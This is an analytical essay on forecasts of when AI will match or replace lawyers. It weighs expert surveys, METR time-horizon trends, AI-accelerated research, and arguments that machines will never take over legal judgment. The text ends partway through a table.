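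People disagree about whether any human ability will still be out of AI's reach in 20 years or more. Hinton doubts it, and he said in New York that AI would eventually acquire every human quality. He expects this to happen first in mathematics, where an AI can make up its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. Lichtenberg also reports a rebuttal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that language models are "interactive fiction" and not new beings. But that is mainly an objection to the idea that AI has experiences, and an AI without them could still write a better legal brief than any person.

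Altman raises another long-run issue: whether people will want other people to do the work even if AI can do it. In the *Die Welt* interview, he said humans will always care about what other humans do. He thinks AI could soon do 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy, and he expects understanding what people want and find useful to become more important.

Hinton's view and Altman's are compatible. An AI might be able to do everything a judge does, and the public might still insist that only a person may send someone to prison. Human judges would then keep their jobs even though AI had surpassed them, and further improvements in AI would not be enough to change that.

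### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave dates for a long list of milestones. Two of the milestones sound almost the same:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
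|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so if machines were better than people at every task in 2047, it is hard to see why they would take another 69 years to become better at every occupation.

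Both survey questions told researchers to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the later date for full automation should not reflect an expectation that employers would take decades to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, nevertheless explains the date this way, describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Both questions also told researchers to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

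Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations the weirdest part of the survey, and noted that it also confused the researchers who ran it. A plausible explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, but the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, so respondents may have been thinking of a surgeon or a nursery teacher, including the small duties that job descriptions leave out.

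The same effect could influence forecasts about law. Someone who considers research, drafting and oral argument separately may expect AI to master each soon. When asked when AI could replace a lawyer they know, the same person may picture that lawyer calming a frightened client and give a date decades later.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely a milestone was by certain years, and asked others for the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. Answers to the first question tended to imply later dates, even though both questions cover the same information.

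One remedy is to stop quoting a single median. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations and reported a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much harder to quote than a median of 2047, but it shows that the researchers as a group were very unsure.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest because the researchers answered it in October 2023, before useful AI agents existed. In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Mid-century was therefore already a standard estimate among experts before language models.

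80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that in recent years every group has shortened its estimates of the time until AGI. It also concludes that none of the groups is especially reliable.

### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

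The institute defined AGI more precisely than most forecasters do. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much as a person doing the same work. In law, the AI would have to outperform a good lawyer at nearly everything a lawyer does at a desk or in conversation.

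The institute's headline gives experts a median date of 2050. But they gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. The 2057 figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

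An AI could surpass good lawyers well before it meets this definition, which also requires it to beat good professionals in every other desk job. If an AI surpassed good lawyers in 2032 but was still worse than a good psychotherapist in 2045, AGI would not yet exist by this standard. The panel's date is therefore better read as a late estimate for any single profession. A footnote in the same article somewhat confusingly defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher because the AI must beat the top human rather than good professionals, but looser because it need not do so on every task.

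The institute also asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than directly asking when it would exist. This makes the panel responsible for deciding whether AGI has arrived. But experts can take years to agree, as the argument over Jensen Huang's declaration in September showed, so a panelist who expects a long argument should give a later date.

Questions about what other panelists will think are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. The expected share of panelists who choose a scenario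 can differ widely from the probability that most of them will. A panelist who is sure that 23 of every 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but would see no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

Critics also complained that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed a great deal of progress, so panelists who expected much less had no option that matched their view.

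The panel's dates may no longer match its members' views. They answered before AI solved its most famous mathematical problems and before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its mind in November. Their expectations had also risen over the previous nine months. Experts still thought AI's effect on society by 2040 would most likely rank with that of electricity, a "technology of the century", but they now thought it more likely than before that AI would be as important as agriculture.

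### How earlier predictions turned out

Two recent attempts to grade AI forecasts reach opposite conclusions. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and scored four as misses, all because the predicted event hadn't happened in time.

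| Forecast | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 | Far too late |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July | Too late |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
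| *AI 2027*, April 2025: a detailed path of progress | Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, later revised to about 75% | Somewhat too early |
| Hinton, 2016: AI makes radiologists obsolete, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and employ them | Too early |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | The Ledger scored it as a miss | Too early |
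| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too early |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | The Ledger scored it as a miss | Too early |

The figures for *AI 2027* come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The Ledger's one correct forecast was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

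The mathematics forecasts missed by the widest margin. In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help to, by 2040. The proof is consistent with that forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it within a year. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even Hinton, who said in May 2026 that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade, may have been too cautious.

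The two scorecards conflict largely because they cover different kinds of forecast. Todd mostly looked at test scores and revenue, while the Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest public predictions". Loud predictions are more likely to be extreme, so many of them will come too early. The Ledger also scores a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Todd's review has the opposite bias, because progress sped up during the period it covers. A similar review of the five years to 2021, when Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed, might have found forecasters too optimistic.

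The forecasts in the table tended to be too late about what AI could do in tests and too early about its effects on a profession or the workforce. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment by now and were right. With so few cases, the table is only a rough guide, but it suggests that AI may be able to do a lawyer's tasks sooner than most experts expect and may replace lawyers later than AI's makers expect.

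Few predictions about lawyers give a date and are precise enough to check. The best known comes from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, who in 2013 estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They gave paralegals a 94% chance and lawyers 3.5%. The number of paralegals in the United States grew over the following decade. That doesn't refute the estimate, which was about technical possibility, but it does mean the estimate was a poor guide to paralegal employment in that period.

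Frey and Osborne thought lawyers were safe from automation because they assumed computers would struggle with jobs that require social intelligence, which they measured partly by how much persuasion and negotiation a job involved. That reasoning has held up less well, since AI now persuades people better than champion debaters do in typed conversations.

Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion has proved more accurate, but he gave no date, so nobody can judge its timing. The deadline for Suleyman's prediction is August 2027.

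### Changes of mind

Prominent forecasters have often changed their predictions of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of named forecasters and shows that almost all who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

The AI Futures Project followed the second part of this pattern. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can fully replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, they moved the dates much earlier. AI was speeding up research at one company by an amount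 that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives, and should revise now if they can already tell which way the next change will go. These dates have swung widely in both directions within two years, which suggests that they depend heavily on the latest evidence and could move again after another surprise. Lifland and colleagues wrote the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

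Frequent revisions also make it easy to remember a forecaster's record selectively. The title of the November update includes the claim that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, "Will Happen in 2027 After All". If it does, people will remember *AI 2027* as a success and forget that its authors moved away from that date in between. Otherwise, critics will remember the title but not the probabilities the authors gave. Reactions to earlier forecasts are similarly selective, with sceptics tending to cite the radiologists and enthusiasts the mathematics.

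### Who gains from an early date

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman all run organisations that sell AI or spend large sums on building it. The belief that AI will soon do most professional work helps them raise money, hire researchers and win customers. For example, a law firm that expects to need AI within a year is more likely to sign a contract for it today.

Critics of the companies can benefit from early dates too. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in AI development, and a forecast for 2027 makes that seem more urgent than one for 2045. They may well want the pause because they believe the forecast, but readers can't easily tell whether the belief or the wish for a pause came first. Legal technology consultants also have a stake in predicting change, because they sell advice about it, and lawyers have a stake in predicting that clients will always want a human, because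 their jobs depend on it.

These interests justify asking for evidence, but they are a poor guide to the size of the error. If self-interest were the main influence, company leaders should have done much worse than superforecasters, who gain nothing from predicting an early date. Over Todd's 18-month period, the leaders did better. They see their companies' unreleased models months before anyone else, which may offset the bias.

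Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders expect within six months will take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they say. Applying this correction to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. The correction comes from short forecasts during a period of fast progress, so it may not work for longer ones. It also applies only to what AI can do. Company leaders have no comparable inside view of how quickly courts, regulators and clients will change.

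## How the dates are argued for and against

People who give an early date usually argue that a measured trend will continue, that AI is starting to speed up its own development, or that AI will surpass people in language as it did in chess and Go. Those who expect a late date mostly point to the mistakes AI makes now, and those who say "never" point to something they think only a person can supply. Most of these arguments were not originally about lawyers, so applying them to lawyers takes an extra step, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

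### Extending the trend in time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can take skilled people before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

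A short formula turns this into a date:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(length of task ÷ 27 hours)

The table applies it to a month and a year of full-time work. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, close to the older pace. Cotra (2026) describes that pace in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
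|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 2.6 | 9 months, to August 2027 | 18 months, to May 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months, to autumn 2028 | 43 months, to mid-2030 |

A lawyer can easily spend 2,000 hours on one large lawsuit. Taken at face value, the trend implies that between 2028 and 2030 an AI will be able to handle such a lawsuit from start to finish with a 50% success rate.

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by about four months.

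The estimate for any single model can be much less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range covers 13 months of progress. METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and METR (2026) warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too low, but it is close to the 27 hours that METR found in November with its new tasks.

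It is harder to settle whether the trend will continue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of a slowdown in its data. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and METR notes that small differences in the early data then imply very different ceilings. The data therefore can't rule out a ceiling or show where one would be.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that an "exponential" rise in AI ability may come from the choice of scale, because no measure of AI ability has units that stay the same size along the whole scale, as degrees Celsius do. This is a good objection to the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent, but a weaker one to the claim that AI can finish longer and longer tasks, because an hour of a lawyer's time is a real unit to whoever pays for it.

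### What half the tasks in software can say about law

An AI with a 50% success rate may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In programming, an automatic test can show which attempts worked, but a company that receives a flawed contract may discover the flaw only when someone sues.

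A client who needs an AI to be 99% reliable would have to wait about 28 months longer than one who accepts 50%. This estimate assumes that each halving of a task's length adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, that an AI can do a task 80% of the time if it is a fifth as long as one it can do half the time, and that the task lengths AI can handle at every level of reliability keep growing at the current pace. Under the first two assumptions, an AI that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 5.4-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes. If the current pace also continues, AI could do a month's work with 99% reliability around the end of 2029, compared with August 2027 for 50% reliability.

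METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher levels, but says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more tasks. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. The 28-month delay depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

Applying the software trend to law is a bigger problem. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the lag between software and law were constant, however, it would delay the date only slightly. If an AI's horizon in law were a tenth of its horizon in software, it would reach today's software horizon in 12 months. Even if it were a thousandth, or about a minute and a half of a lawyer's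 time, the delay would be only three years.

That calculation assumes that horizons in law double as fast as in software, but the reason law lags may also slow the doubling. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR describes them as "cleaner" than real work. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when its work was assessed as a whole rather than scored automatically. METR also compares its human workers to new hires, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. An established lawyer knows the client's business and history, and that knowledge is much of what the client pays for.

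METR's newer tests include some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluating arguments is part of the work of lawyers and judges, so the second result is more relevant to law than any programming score, though one test can't show how fast the gap is closing.

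In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is large even in software. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that convert a general index of AI ability into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

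The 80% standard probably exaggerates the difference. If a fifth of the tasks researchers give an AI are impossible or badly explained, nobody could succeed at more than 80% of them. The difference looks smaller at 50%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. That is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, or a year's delay at the current pace.

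Naam's point about growth is therefore more important than his ratios. If the real-world horizon is ten times shorter but doubles just as fast, that delays the table's dates by a year. If it doubles much more slowly, those dates have little to do with when a client could rely on an AI. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish how fast it doubles, but no other evidence would do more to confirm or undermine the argument from the trend.

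### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also be faster than the trend. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, each new generation should arrive sooner than the last, and dates based on today's pace will be too late.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this argument into three steps. First, better AI has to supply much more research labour. Second, that labour has to raise total research effort, even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. Third, the greater effort has to produce better AI, although the easiest discoveries may already be gone. If any step is weak enough, the loop speeds up progress only temporarily instead of causing an explosion.

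The main evidence for the first two steps comes from METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI ability was advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings. It also discloses that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

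The commentator nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them at scale to reason before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. A change in training method speeds up progress once, while a loop in which AI improves AI should keep speeding it up. If Anthropic's pace is still about double its earlier rate in late 2027, the one-off explanation will be much more plausible.

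OpenAI published a second kind of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes tracking AI progress with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI expresses this loss as log-perplexity, and lower is better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between about 2.1 equally likely continuations.

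*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take roughly three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

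The figures are good evidence against the view that larger-scale training has stopped improving models. Hinton told Tyson in February that this was an open question, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as an answer. The figures are much weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration. The forum commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president described a model from around March 2026, when the acceleration begins, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that account, the acceleration came from human work that had been held up.

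The measure also has faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, a suspicion that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Two broader indices of ability show no such bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a lower score is only indirect evidence of better legal drafting.

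One of METR's own results is evidence against this. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and the models that tried it for METR produced nothing its staff could use. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as another task where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

Research at Anthropic could have doubled in pace despite these weaknesses. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work, such as coding and running experiments, ten times faster, and doesn't help with the other 40%, such as thinking of new methods. The work then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.46 of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over some of the other 40%.

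In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Davidson now considers early automation of AI research much more likely, but an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

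The argument for an early date in law also depends on the premise that better AI research will produce a better AI lawyer. That would happen easily if legal work required only general intelligence. If a legal AI also needs feedback on its legal work, then even a large number of automated researchers would still have to wait for court decisions.

### What would count as a win in law

Hinton expects AI to surpass people at language because of what happened with the board game Go. In the interview with Tyson transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained that early neural networks for Go learned to imitate expert moves. A program that only imitates can't become much better than the experts, and it eventually runs out of expert games. Later programs played against themselves, which gave them an endless supply of new games to learn from, and they became far better than any person. Hinton compares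 this to a nuclear reactor that makes its own fuel.

Hinton thinks language models are still mostly at the first stage, because predicting the next word in a human document is much like predicting an expert's next move. But a model that can reason could check its beliefs against each other. If two beliefs imply a third that it rejects, one of its beliefs or its reasoning must be wrong, and the model can learn from the conflict without new data. He believes that Google's Gemini already does some of this.

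His first premise, that imitation stops improving a model near the level of the experts, is only partly true when the model imitates many experts. Such a model can combine one lawyer's knowledge of tax with another's skill at drafting and average out individual mistakes. This could explain how AI beat most of the law professors in the blind comparison without anything like self-play. But knowing everything that existing lawyers know isn't enough to make a model better than every human lawyer.

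Another objection to the comparison with games comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that machines win at chess because they can look further ahead, an ability that helps little in most human tasks. Hinton has a good reply. Deep Blue did win by searching millions of positions, but AlphaZero, a later program that learned from self-play, relies much more on something like intuition and makes brilliant sacrifices whose purpose becomes clear only several moves later. A good advocate's skill is much closer to learned intuition than to brute-force search.

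The weakest premise is that checking for consistency can replace winning as a training signal. The rules of Go settle who won immediately and beyond dispute, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from self-play alone, playing 4.9 million games in three days. An inconsistency shows that some belief is wrong but not which one, and a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. In the dispute over floor tiles, two lawyers could each build a consistent account of the law, one in which the builder gets his $3,000 and one in which he doesn't.

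Mathematics has a better substitute for winning, because a computer can check proofs. An AI can attempt the same theorem thousands of times, keep the proofs that pass and train on them. This kind of training drove the gains in mathematics and programming, according to Newsroom America, and it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm.

A court's verdict is a poor signal for this purpose. It can take years, most disputes settle before there is one, and a higher court may reverse it. It also depends on the judge, the witnesses and the opponent as well as on the advocacy. If a new way of opening a case raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, an AI would need about 1,600 verdicts with the new opening and another 1,600 with the old one to detect the improvement reliably by the usual statistical standards. A Go program could play that many games in about an hour, but a law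 firm might need decades to collect that many verdicts, and the law would have changed by then.

Developers could replace the court with a simulated judge that decides thousands of cases an hour. But unlike a Go program, which trains on the actual game, the AI would train on an approximation of a real judge. It would learn whatever arguments succeed in the simulation, including those that succeed because of the simulation's mistakes, and better advocacy can already sway AI judges on hard questions. Developers could use real judgments to correct the simulation, though this would bring back some of the delay and noise.

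Some legal work gives quicker feedback. A program can check whether a case exists, a quotation is accurate or a deadline calculation is right. Lawyers can write a checklist for a document review once and use it to grade thousands of attempts. Training on this feedback should improve research, review and routine drafting much faster than it improves decisions about whether to settle.

Developers can also measure how well an AI persuades ordinary people fairly well, because a company can ask thousands of people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Training an AI to change minds is much easier than training it to be right about a contested point of law. If developers train for what is easiest to measure, AI will become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at legal judgment, much as Altman predicted in 2023.

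### From hard questions to easy ones

Unikowsky has an argument that doesn't depend on any trend. He takes Claude's answer about the Twenty-First Amendment as a sign that AI is vastly better than people at hard questions, and reasons that it should therefore be better at easy ones too, just as computers beat people at multiplying both 100-digit and two-digit numbers. He concedes that people might have some subtle advantage on easy questions, but asks what theory would explain it.

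In multiplication, the inference is close to a proof because the hard problem consists of easy ones. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 multiplications of single digits. A machine that got each one right 99.9% of the time would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts. Any machine that reliably multiplies 100-digit numbers must therefore be nearly perfect at multiplying single digits.

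Being able to answer a hard question in court doesn't guarantee being able to answer an easier one. A judge may ask what the client will accept, or whether a fact is in dispute, and knowing obscure constitutional amendments doesn't help with either. Unikowsky's question was hard for a person because it required quickly linking two unrelated subjects. It was probably never hard for Claude, because a language model has read about both and produces text quickly. The theory he asks for is that "hard" and "easy" describe difficulty for people, and AI may rank the same questions in a different order.

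The uneven results of current models support this theory. GPT-6 Astra does much better at research-level mathematics than at operating an ordinary computer, which most office workers would find far easier. GPT-5 also reliably succeeded at some of METR's tasks and reliably failed at others that take people about the same time.

Hinton gave Tyson an example of an easy question that both people and machines can get wrong. A boat carries a captain and 35 sheep. How old is the captain? Many ten-year-olds answer 35, since it is the only number given and a plausible age. Hinton said AI systems sometimes make similar mistakes. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Claude, similarly, should have kept to its first response to Unikowsky, that the amendment was irrelevant. Its most impressive answer was also the kind of easy mistake that Unikowsky thinks a stronger machine shouldn't make.

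His argument is stronger as a claim about probability. Skills tend to go together, so an AI that answers most of the hard questions in a hearing well will probably answer most of the easy ones well too. The argument is also stronger when time is short, since nearly everyone would lose to an AI if both had ten seconds to read the briefs. But a human advocate has months to prepare, and may be able to win if the AI gets just one easy question wrong.

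### From today's errors to a distant date

Predicting from AI's current error rate when it will outperform lawyers requires an estimate of how fast that rate is falling. Sceptics often treat current errors as lasting limits, concluding that lawyers are safe for decades because a model invents a case, concedes a good point or misses a clause in a contract.

The results on the Legal Agent Benchmark show how much the date depends on that estimate. In Vals AI's version, the best model meets 96.3% of the individual requirements, so it misses 3.7%. Suppose a task has 30 independent requirements and a client wants all of them met nine times out of ten. The AI could then miss only about 0.35% of requirements, about a tenth of the current rate, so the rate would have to halve about 3.4 times. That would take less than two years if the rate halves every six months, but almost seven if it halves every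 two years.

An AI's current errors are much stronger evidence for a later date when more training won't remove their cause. An AI that lacks access to what a client said in a private meeting will keep missing that information until someone provides it, however capable the AI becomes. If courts produce too few verdicts for an AI to learn from, the next model will have too few as well. Invented citations are weaker evidence because a program can look each one up.

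It also helps to know whether an error has persisted through several generations of models. Naam's argument is more useful here than a list of embarrassing failures because it concerns how slowly performance on real work improved, though it covers only four months. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations shows that AI couldn't do this kind of work in November 2026, but not whether the next models will be able to.

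Enthusiasts make the same mistake in reverse when they treat one impressive success as a sign that other skills will soon follow. An AI's answer to a Supreme Court justice, good or bad, doesn't show whether AI will get better at cross-examination or how quickly.

### From human judgment to "never"

The arguments for "never" don't depend on how fast AI is improving. They hold that something about law is closed to machines for good. Some concern what an AI could do, and others concern what people will let it do or how they will receive it:

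| Argument | What it concerns | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't exercise judgment where the law runs out | Ability | Experts prefer its decisions in blind comparisons |
| AI has no human life to draw on, so it can't move people as a person can | Ability | Real listeners respond to it as strongly |
| Judges won't take an AI advocate seriously | Reception | Judges change their minds |
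| AI can't answer for its mistakes | Permission | Insurance, new liability rules or a lawyer who vouches for the work |
| Only a person may pass judgment on a person | Permission | The public comes to accept AI judges |

The argument from judgment succeeds only if machines can't have human judgment and nothing else could do the same work. The second condition is very hard to establish. Go players once thought that good play required human intuition, but programs later won, whether or not they had any. People who make this argument could reply that Go has a winner, while a hard legal case may have no right answer. But the lack of a right answer would make it as hard to show that people judge well as to show that an AI does.

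Hinton told Tyson that AI will certainly become more intelligent than people, but that it may need experiences like ours to create things that mean a great deal to us. For example, an AI can't die as a person does, because somebody can store a copy and run it again later, and this might limit its plea to a jury for mercy. However, language models learn from what people have written about death and loss, and listeners react to the speech rather than to the speaker's life. An AI has already raised more money for a children's charity than professional fundraisers did, though this was in a typed chat and the gifts were pennies.

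The claim that judges won't listen to AI doesn't show that AI would argue badly. Unikowsky calls it a tautology, because if judges decide to discount AI arguments, AI will be a less effective advocate for that reason alone. He also argues that courts would risk little by letting AI speak, since written briefs usually matter more to the outcome than the hearing does. If he is right, AI would also gain less from being the best speaker at the hearing.

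Accountability is a real reason to want a lawyer today, but it need not be permanent. Insurance or new liability rules could remove that reason without changing the AI's ability, so people who rely on this argument are predicting what insurers, legislatures and courts will do.

The argument that only people should judge people is different because better AI can't answer it. A defendant might accept that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still object to being sentenced by one. The argument is also much narrower than "AI will never replace lawyers". It applies most strongly to judges and juries, less to advocates, and almost not at all to a company reviewing its own contracts. Because it concerns what ought to happen, it supports a prediction of "never" only if every country permanently accepts it, including those with few lawyers and long court queues.

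### Driving in fog

Hinton compares predicting the future of AI to driving in fog. In clear air at night, a car's tail lights fade slowly with distance, and a driver twice as far behind receives a quarter of the light. Fog removes the same fraction of the light over every 100 metres, so if 1% gets through the first 100 metres, only 1% of that gets through the next 100. The driver can see nearby cars quite well but almost nothing beyond a certain distance, as if there were a wall.

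Exponential progress has a similar effect on forecasts. The table shows the time horizon that follows from METR's figure of 27 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months and if it doubles every seven:

| Time after November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
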